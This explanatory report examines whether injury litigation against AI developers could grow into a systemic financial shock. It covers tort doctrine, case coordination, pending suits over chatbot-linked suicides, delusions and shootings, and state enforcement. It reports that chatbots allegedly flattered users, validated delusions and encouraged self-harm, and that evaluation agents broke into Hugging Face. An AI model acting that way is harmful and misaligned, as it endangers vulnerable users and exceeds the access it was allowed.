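# Could mass tort litigation against AI developers become a systemic financial shock?

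## What is a mass tort, and when does a large loss become a systemic shock?

A mass tort is a large number of individual injury claims over one product or one course of conduct. Courts handle the claims together, but each claimant keeps a separate case, which ends in a trial, settlement or dismissal. In the United States, people have brought such claims over asbestos, tobacco, opioids and many medicines and medical devices, and the asbestos claims bankrupted many companies. People have begun to sue AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI that train AI models and offer them to the public. Whether those suits could grow to a comparable scale is mainly a legal question, but judging whether the damage could then spread beyond the developers and their shareholders to lenders, insurers and the wider economy requires financial concepts.

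### Torts, negligence and defective products

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay. The person who sues, the plaintiff, must show that the defendant caused the loss. Textbooks such as the University of Iowa's *Introduction to Tort Law* sort torts into intentional wrongs, negligence and strict liability. Claims over products rest mostly on the last two.

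Negligence is carelessness that breaches a legal duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* says the plaintiff must show a duty, a breach of it, and a legally recognised injury caused by the breach. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even if it has no contract with them. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, an AI developer that is careless in building, storing or releasing a model may therefore owe damages for physical harm or damaged property under existing law.

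The classic statement of strict product liability is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, endorsed in 1965. Under this rule, a commercial seller must pay for physical harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took all possible care and never dealt with the injured person. The vast majority of states have adopted it, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. One reason courts give for the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can often bear a loss, or insure against it, better than the person it hurt. That reasoning assumes the loss is small enough for a business and its insurers to bear.

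Strict liability does not make a seller pay for every injury. People get hurt by products that work exactly as they should, as the teaching text at Open Casebook points out, so the plaintiff still has to prove a defect and show that it caused the harm. In 1998 the American Law Institute replaced section 402A with a text that recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design.
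- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk, and leaving them out has the same result.

Courts enforce the distinctions between categories of product defect. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas jury awarded $215,380 to the owner of a pickup truck whose rear axle had come loose. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Without that question, the jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

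The distinction also affects how many people can bring the same claim. A departure from specification usually affects one unit or one batch, whereas a bad design or a missing warning affects everybody who used the product. A chatbot's users all talk to much the same model, so claims against its developer will nearly always concern design or warnings. For these claims, the 1998 text requires the plaintiff to identify a precaution that the seller could reasonably have taken. This requirement, which remains controversial, brings back something close to a test of reasonable conduct.

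A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. If the defendant's conduct was bad enough, a jury may add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages must be reasonable and proportionate to the harm and to the compensatory damages, according to a summary on the legal website Justia. Any estimate of a defendant's total exposure therefore has to start from the injuries, even if the punitive damages turn out to be larger.

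### One claim from filing to settlement

Suppose a man in Ohio asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can take alongside his other medicines, follows the answer and loses most of his kidney function. (This example and its dollar figures are invented.) His lawyer sues the developer in a federal court in Ohio. She alleges a design defect, because a filter that refused dosing questions would have been a reasonable alternative. She also alleges failure to warn, and negligence, because the developer's own testers had seen similar errors. She seeks $2 million in compensation plus punitive damages. Among other defenses, the developer argues that a stream of text is not a product.

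Other people with similar injuries sue in other states. The federal statute on multidistrict litigation, 28 U.S.C. § 1407, allows a panel of judges to send cases that share questions of fact to a single district court for everything before trial. California's state courts have their own version, the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. The federal panel often refuses requests. In the year to September 2025 it received 39, granted 19 and denied 14, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* (2025). Once a coordinated proceeding exists, it attracts more claims. During the same year the panel moved 1,398 cases from other courts, while lawyers filed 36,337 directly in the coordinating districts. Suppose that after two years, 3,000 claims over the chatbot are before one judge.

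Discovery comes next, and each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. All 3,000 claimants can use the developer's internal test results once produced, so the cost per claimant of proving what the company knew falls as more claims are added. The shared procedure can also help the defendant, because most of the claims may fail together if the judge finds the plaintiffs' scientific evidence too weak to put before a jury.

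If the claims survive, the judge and the lawyers choose a few representative cases for early trials, called bellwether trials. Suppose there are five. The developer wins two, and juries in the other three award $1 million, $2 million and $6 million. The average over all five is $1.8 million, which implies a total of $5.4 billion for 3,000 claims. Without the $6 million verdict, the average falls to $750,000 and the total to $2.25 billion. These verdicts don't bind the other claimants. *Bellwether Trials*, a guide for judges from Stanford's Rhode Center, also records the concern that inferring the value of one person's claim from another person's trial unfairly denies the first person an individual hearing.

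The number of claims with merit is also uncertain. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Mass Torts, Minimal Merit* cites an estimate that 20% to 30% of the claims in such proceedings, and perhaps as many as half, are marginal or frivolous. The institute campaigns for defendants, but the estimate came from a subcommittee that advises the federal courts on their rules. If 30% of the chatbot claims are worthless, the two totals fall to $3.8 billion and $1.6 billion. The same five trials therefore support totals that differ by a factor of more than three, and multiplying a headline verdict by a headline count of plaintiffs gives a figure near the top of that range or above it.

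Both sides now have reason to bargain. According to LawShelf's *Multidistrict Litigation*, grouping the cases may increase the pressure on a defendant to offer all claimants a single deal, called a global settlement. The developer offers $1.5 billion, paid over three years, if 95% of the claimants accept. People on dialysis would receive more than people who spent a few nights in hospital. The man in Ohio accepts $600,000, before his lawyer's fee.

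A case that the coordinating court does not close is supposed to go back to its original court for trial, but this almost never happens. Of the 1,309,868 actions centralised since 1968, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation has sent back 17,678, or about 1.3%. The coordinating courts closed nearly 1.1 million, and 197,118 were still pending in September 2025.

Mass torts often take years to resolve. The average active proceeding in the database of Verisk, an insurance data company, dates from 2019, according to Insurance Business' *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape*. The largest, over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, has taken in 71,601 actions, of which 68,914 were still open on 3 August 2026, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026).

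### Class actions and suits by states

In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The result binds the whole class, though in most damages cases members can opt out. This works well when people all lost the same thing in the same way, such as through an overcharge, but poorly for bodily injury, because claimants differ in their medical history, how they used the product and what else might have made them ill. The two forms often occur together. Of the 158 coordinated federal proceedings pending in September 2025, 107 contained class allegations. Not every coordinated proceeding is a mass tort. One of the 158 consisted of 13 copyright suits against OpenAI, which concern copying, not injury.

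A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, sues in the public interest, usually under a consumer protection law. The state typically asks for civil penalties and an order that changes the company's conduct. Penalties are commonly charged for each violation, and the state does not have to prove that the product made a particular person ill. A single suit can therefore cost a company a large sum without thousands of plaintiffs, and states may still sue a company that has settled with its injured users.

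### What makes a loss systemic

Any of these suits could cost a company billions of dollars, but central banks would not call that a systemic event. The standard definition comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote for the G20 governments after the financial crisis. It defines a systemic event as a disruption to the flow of financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. In *Financial stability and the European Central Bank*, Mersch (2018) gave that bank's very similar wording but conceded that no definition of financial stability is widely accepted.

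Under the 2009 definition, the original shock may come from outside the financial system, as a court judgment would. A sharp rise in the cost of a financial service counts as a disruption, even if the service remains available. These services include risk management as well as credit and payments, so a general cutback in liability insurance could qualify if it did enough damage to ordinary business. A fall in asset prices is systemic if it weakens financial institutions so much that they cut back their services, but not if it only makes people poorer and leads them to spend less.

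Borrowing most often turns a large loss into a systemic shock. Suppose a pension fund and a trading firm each hold $100 million of shares in an AI developer, and the shares fall by 10%. The pension fund bought with its own money and is $10 million poorer. The trading firm put in $5 million and borrowed the rest, so it loses its whole stake and its lenders are $5 million short. If the loans come up for renewal every night, the lenders will refuse to renew at the first sign of trouble. The firm then has to sell its shares at whatever price it can get, which lowers the value of everyone else's shares in the developer.

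The last two American busts before the pandemic show the difference between a large loss and a systemic shock. The fall in dot-com shares from 2000 to 2002 destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, but the recession that followed was short and mild, with no major financial instability. Losses on subprime mortgages were far smaller, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, yet they set off the crisis of 2007 to 2009. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2012) attributed the contrast to who held the losses. Dot-com losses were spread across many kinds of investors, while mortgage losses were concentrated in highly leveraged banks, broker-dealers and securitisation vehicles, many of which relied on short-term loans. When lenders withdrew, these firms rushed to sell assets and credit became scarce.

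Bernanke had a stake in this account because it helps to justify the emergency lending he oversaw. But the economist Markus Brunnermeier noticed the same disproportion, and in *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* he set out to explain how modest mortgage losses could do such damage. Bernanke (2018) again attributed the recession's unusual severity mainly to the panic in funding markets, but acknowledged that damaged household finances probably deepened the initial downturn and slowed the recovery. So a loss of wealth alone can hurt an economy without being systemic.

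In his 2012 speech Bernanke also separated triggers, the events that start a crisis, from vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that spread it. A wave of verdicts against AI developers would be a trigger. How much harm it did would depend on weaknesses already in place, and four tests help to look for them:

1. How large is the loss? The relevant comparison is with the resources of those who must absorb it. A sum that ruins one developer may be trivial for the financial system.
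2. How fast must someone recognise or pay it? Asbestos defendants and their insurers paid over decades. But recognition can run far ahead of payment: US accounting rules require a company to book a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it, and investors may mark down the shares on the day of a verdict.
3. Who bears it? The candidates include the developer's shareholders, its lenders, its insurers and the injured people themselves, who go unpaid if the company cannot pay.
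4. Are those bearers leveraged, or connected to others? The 2009 guidance adds that institutions too small to matter singly can matter together if they fall into distress at the same time, as insurers with similar policies might. Under this test the debt raised to build AI data centres deserves at least as much attention as the developers' share prices.

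## What are AI developers being sued for, and how fast are the claims growing?

By early December 2026, people had filed dozens of injury suits against AI developers in US courts, and ten states had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Most of the early suits concerned long conversations between a chatbot and a person in distress. Later suits also concerned shootings, medical advice, children's data and a break-in by autonomous agents. No injury claim against an AI developer appears to have reached a jury verdict, so nearly everything known about these cases comes from the two sides' filings and statements.

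### Three cases and the harm they allege

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide after months of conversation on the service. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company. Her claims included product liability, negligence and breach of Florida's consumer protection law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which can pay more in damages than a start-up can. The judge kept Google in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it helped to launch and sustain Character.AI and knew of the chatbot's dangers, according to Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group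 on Garcia's side.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say ChatGPT began as his homework assistant and became his "suicide coach", Courthouse News reported. They claim the chatbot worked as designed, "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI* the parents plead design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims could survive even if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

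Both sides rely on Adam's chat history. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that, by his own account in the chats, he had shown risk factors such as recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The suits from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, rest on a different theory. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to the authorities. About two dozen other people were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account but did not alert the police. She opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered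 only after the shooting. In April the families of seven victims sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and that the version of ChatGPT was dangerously defective (Michigan Public, 2026).

Thirty more people who were at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision. Altman has apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, said they would probably seek more than US$1 billion (CP24, 2026), though a lawyer's demand is poor evidence of what a jury would award.

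Garcia and the Raines sued over a chatbot's conversations with their own child. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs blame OpenAI for failing to act on someone else's use of ChatGPT, so they need not have used it themselves. Under this theory, dozens of people can sue over a single user, and 37 suits have already been filed over this one.

### Delusions, killings, medical advice, data and agents

Three of the eight cases that lawyers first asked California's courts to group concern living users who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Their harms include involuntary hospitalization, damaged professional reputations and debt, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025). Mariah Hill and Garrett Works filed similar claims in October 2026. Such a claim is probably worth less than a death claim, but many more people could bring one.

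Delusions also figure in suits over killings. In Connecticut, a man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had endorsed his belief in a conspiracy centred on her. Fortune (2025) called its suit the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, and the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The son's estate has also sued. In April 2026 a federal judge let that case proceed alongside the state case and said that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law, according to Courthouse News.

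Google faces a comparable suit, *Gavalas v. Google*. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, Google's chatbot Gemini drew a man into a delusion and sent him, armed with knives, to a place near Miami's airport. He later died by suicide. Edelson also represents a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her. She says OpenAI's systems had deactivated his account and a human reviewer restored it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

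The medical cases are closer to the hypothetical kidney claim described earlier, because the plaintiff can point to a specific piece of advice and a physical result. The suicide cases depend instead on the cumulative effect of months of conversation. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In another suit, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

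Plaintiffs can sue over children's data without claiming bodily injury. On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. If OpenAI handled every child's data in much the same way, the case suits a class action better than any of the injury claims.

Suits over autonomous agents began with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A coalition of 15 states then demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November,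 alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Because the direct victims were companies rather than thousands of injured people, the incident so far exposes OpenAI to state enforcement more than to a mass tort. But agents that broke into a bank or a hospital network could injure many people at once.

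### The states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It sued under common law and the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Attorney General James Uthmeier said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the product, according to Fischer in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting.

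Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed separately in its own courts, but the same outside lawyers worked on the complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples range from encouraging violence and suicide to giving bad tax advice. They also object to the collection of children's data and cite the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

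Florida, California and the eight October plaintiffs bring the number of states suing OpenAI to ten. Some lists also include Pennsylvania. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on a legal blog, does so, but the complaint it links to is against Character.AI and dates from May. A Pennsylvania suit against OpenAI in May would also have preceded Florida's in June, which was the first by a state. Bernard and Hendrix leave Pennsylvania out too, counting nine state courts, those of Florida and the eight October plaintiffs.

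States have filed ten suits, far fewer than private plaintiffs have, but each covers conduct towards all of a state's residents. The eight complaints share so much text that other states can copy them with little work. OpenAI must also defend the same conduct in several courts, and a win in Idaho would not bind a court in Iowa.

### How fast the number has grown

On 2 November 2025 the same blog's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed six product liability suits against AI developers in the United States. Five were against Character.AI and Google, and the sixth was the Raines' suit. Four days later the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, which raised the total recorded by Chat GPT Is Eating the World to 13. All seven concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI allegedly released in a hurry and without proper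 testing (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025).

The seven plaintiffs then asked California's courts to group their cases with the Raines'. Their lawyers called chatbot injuries "a newly emerging mass tort" and stressed that all eight cases concerned the same version of the same product, with its memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and tendency to flatter. Five of the eight cases involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

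OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the Adams estate, opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted it on 3 February, coordinating twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI had good reason to want this because the order halted all twelve cases, including the Raines', until a coordinating judge took over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers organise established mass torts in the same way.

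The published counts cover different things and do not form one series:

| Date | Counted by | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2025 | Chat GPT Is Eating the World | Product liability suits, all developers | 6 |
| 7 November 2025 | Chat GPT Is Eating the World | Product liability suits, all developers | 13 |
| 3 February 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Cases in California proceeding No. 5431 | 12 |
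| Before 2 September 2026 | Bond | Suits over mental or physical harm, all developers | More than 30 |
| 15 October 2026 | Chat GPT Is Eating the World | Tort and state suits against OpenAI alone | About 80 |

The blog's author calls the last figure unofficial, but it is about right. Bond's count of "more than 30", the 30 Tumbler Ridge suits filed in September, and the 12 suits that states and individuals filed on 14 October add up to at least 72. Some of these name developers other than OpenAI, but Bond counted only suits over mental or physical harm, while the blog also tracks defamation.

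The claims have spread less widely than the total of 80 suits suggests, because Tumbler Ridge accounts for 37 of them and states filed nine. That leaves about 34 other private suits against OpenAI, up from nine on 7 November 2025 (eight over product liability and one over defamation). Their number has roughly quadrupled in eleven months, and at that pace it would pass 10,000 in about four years. This projection is little more than a guess, because the numbers are small and dockets tend to grow in jumps after a ruling or a large verdict.

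### What developers have paid

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so there is still no public figure for what a developer would pay over a death that a jury might blame on a chatbot. The San Francisco cases have not produced one either. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

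OpenAI has won at least one tort case, a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a party to a federal lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to Thyagarajan's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to a far larger payment over a different kind of claim. It settled a class action over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement shows that a developer can pay a ten-figure sum and stay in business, but it is a poor guide to injury claims. Nobody had to show how a chatbot had affected a particular author's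 mental state. Copyright law lets a court award damages per work without proof of loss, and the books were easy to list and count.

### From dozens of claims to tens of thousands

The pool of possible claimants is very large. The petition for coordination cited OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, of whom 67.7 million were in the United States. If about one in 2,250 of those U.S. users sued, there would be 30,000 claims. All users had much the same product design, so claimants could share any evidence found in discovery.

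Lawyers are also looking for clients. Edelson's website offers free consultations to anyone harmed by a chatbot, and the firm says it already represents dozens of families. The Lanier Law Firm, which has a long record in talc and opioid trials, signed the petition for coordination, and the trial firm McKool Smith joined two of the October suits. Outside investors may also finance cases in return for a share of any recovery. Plaintiffs often do not have to reveal such funding, so its role in the AI suits is unclear.

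Other dockets have grown quickly from a similar size. Federal judges grouped 64 opioid cases in 2017, and more than 3,000 followed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), an opinion article by the litigator Hayden Miller. The federal proceeding on social media addiction, which began in 2022, had reached 2,634 cases by April 2026. Most of the opioid plaintiffs were states, local governments and tribes, not injured individuals, which weakens that comparison. Miller's point about violence is stronger. As more people use chatbots, more killers will have chat histories for lawyers to examine, even if chatbots do not make anyone more violent. The United States had 503 mass shootings and 667 murder-suicides in 2024. Gun makers enjoy broad legal immunity, so victims have a reason to look for another defendant.

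The same reasoning applies to suicide, and it also shows why many claims could fail. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States, and ChatGPT's weekly users there are roughly a fifth of the population. If they die at the national rate, about 10,000 of them die by suicide each year regardless of what ChatGPT tells them. All of their families could ask a lawyer to read the chats. To win, however, a family must show that the chatbot made the difference in that one death, and OpenAI's answer to the Raines shows how it will contest this. Plaintiffs' lawyers seem well aware of the problem. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), had no history of mental illness and died after philosophical conversations that ChatGPT had started unprompted. If only families with facts as clear as those the Habibs allege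 can win, the number of valuable claims may stay in the hundreds.

Differences between the injuries may also prevent courts from grouping the claims. The federal panel that groups cases is reluctant to do so when it cannot limit the range of defendants and claims, according to the law firm Dechert. Suits over one OpenAI model would be easier to group than suits over every chatbot and every kind of harm. If most of the psychological injuries came from GPT-4o, as many of the plaintiffs allege, new claims should dwindle once people stop using that model.

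The number of claims also depends on who may sue in an American court. Nine in ten ChatGPT users live outside the United States, and plaintiffs from Canada and Lebanon have already sued in California. OpenAI has asked the federal judge to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada, arguing that most of the witnesses and evidence are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). If the judge agrees, the ruling will remove nearly half of the American tort cases against OpenAI and make it harder for users outside the United States to get before an American jury.

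## Which legal questions decide whether AI claims can succeed in large numbers?

Wherever the Tumbler Ridge families sue, OpenAI will raise defences that developers raise against nearly every injury claim. Some of these could defeat thousands of claims at once. If a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, or that federal law protects the text it generates, the same reasoning would apply to everyone who used that chatbot. But a jury would have to decide causation separately for each plaintiff, based on what happened to that person.

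Which court decides also matters, because tort law is mostly state law. Courts in California and Florida can disagree about what counts as a product, and the US Supreme Court cannot settle the disagreement. Of the main defences, only Section 230 and the First Amendment rest on federal law and could end claims nationwide. Nearly all the rulings so far are on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a developer that loses one can still win later on the evidence.

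### Product or service

Plaintiffs argue that a chatbot is a mass-marketed product with a design, much like a car. If courts agree, plaintiffs can sue under strict liability without having to prove carelessness. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer may also have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Developers answer that they provide a service, which is how courts have typically viewed software, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In May 2026, Google told a federal court in San Jose that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's changing outputs, according to the legal news service Mealey's Artificial Intelligence (2026). Old cases about books support this position. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claims of two mushroom hunters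 who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that product liability law does not cover the ideas and expression in a book. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida issued the leading AI ruling in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI. She treated the app as a product so long as the defect arose from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. A missing age check counts as a design defect under that test. The tendency of some models to flatter and agree with users is harder to classify. Plaintiffs call it a design choice because training produces it, but users encounter it only in the words the model generates.

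Lawyers disagree about how much the Conway ruling resolved. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as confirmation that courts now look at the function and design of software, first in social media cases and then in AI cases. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which advises defendants, treats the question as open. The more cautious reading seems right, because the case settled before any appeals court could review the ruling, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

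A ruling that AI systems are not products would hurt plaintiffs less than one might expect, because they could still sue for negligence. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles County Superior Court judge ruled that social media platforms are not products but let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in their design and operation (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Plaintiffs in a negligence case have to prove carelessness, but they can share the evidence for it with one another.

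The type of injury can be a bigger obstacle. According to Arnold & Porter, a federal judge in New York dismissed gambling addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings in December 2025 because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. A similar ruling on chatbots would exclude many of the delusion claims, in which the harm is mostly psychological or financial.

### Section 230

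Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally cannot sue Facebook over what another user posts. The protection does not apply when the service itself is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

Plaintiffs say this describes a chatbot exactly, because the model composes the sentences. Developers may reply that a model only remixes other people's writing from its training data and the user's prompts. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this reply should fail whenever the harmful statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The reply looks stronger when a user has worked hard to extract a particular answer. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in the magazine *Reason*, has suggested that courts could treat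 the model and the user as co-creators, a status without clear precedent.

Whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI is still unsettled, though journalists have reported otherwise. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, wrote in June that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Two months later, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the law's application to generative AI an issue of first impression, meaning one that no court has yet resolved. The nearest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (Northern District of California, 24 March 2026), concerned advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped to produce. The judge treated whether Meta had contributed enough to lose its immunity as a question of fact. In December 2024 the same court had upheld immunity for X's use of AI to moderate users' posts, but moderation is much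 less like a chatbot writing text.

Character.AI did not plead Section 230 against Garcia. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that the company had in effect recognised that the defence probably does not work for chatbots. The news aggregator AllMind's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI did plead it against the Raines, so the San Francisco court may have to decide whether it works.

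Plaintiffs can also try to avoid the issue by suing over features such as memory or missing age checks instead of the text. On 10 April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's suit over Instagram proceed on a similar theory, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) describes. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) accused the judges of reinterpreting the statute from scratch, after more than a thousand decisions, to reach the result they wanted. If the US Supreme Court agreed with that criticism, design claims against chatbots would be in danger too, although developers would still have to show that someone else wrote the text.

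### Protected speech

The First Amendment limits damages for speech as well as bans on it. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs, which did not direct anyone to immediate suicide. Developers can argue that chatbot output deserves the same protection, and that users have a right to receive it. Plaintiffs answer that a chatbot, unlike a song, replies to one person's stated plans, and that no human chooses its words.

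Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage of Garcia's case. Futurism quotes her as writing that Character.AI and Google had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow opposed that defense in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

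This defence is hard to combine with Section 230, because a developer that claims the output as its own expression weakens its argument that somebody else provided the information. It could also lose both arguments. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California held that social media feeds are not the platforms' own speech because they reflect their users' interests. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) infers that features which add to users' content may have neither protection. The platforms have appealed the ruling.

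Even a ruling that chatbots produce speech would not stop every claim, since the law allows some suits over words. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware court let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation suit against Google over false accusations by its chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). But defamation law has settled rules about which statements people can sue over, and no comparable body of civil law covers encouraging a suicide. The speech defence is therefore a greater threat to the plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases.

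### Causation

Even if plaintiffs win all three arguments, each still has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, rarely has a cause other than asbestos, so claimants with that diagnosis mainly have to prove whose asbestos they breathed. Suicide, by contrast, has many causes, and most people who die by it have never had a harmful conversation with a chatbot.

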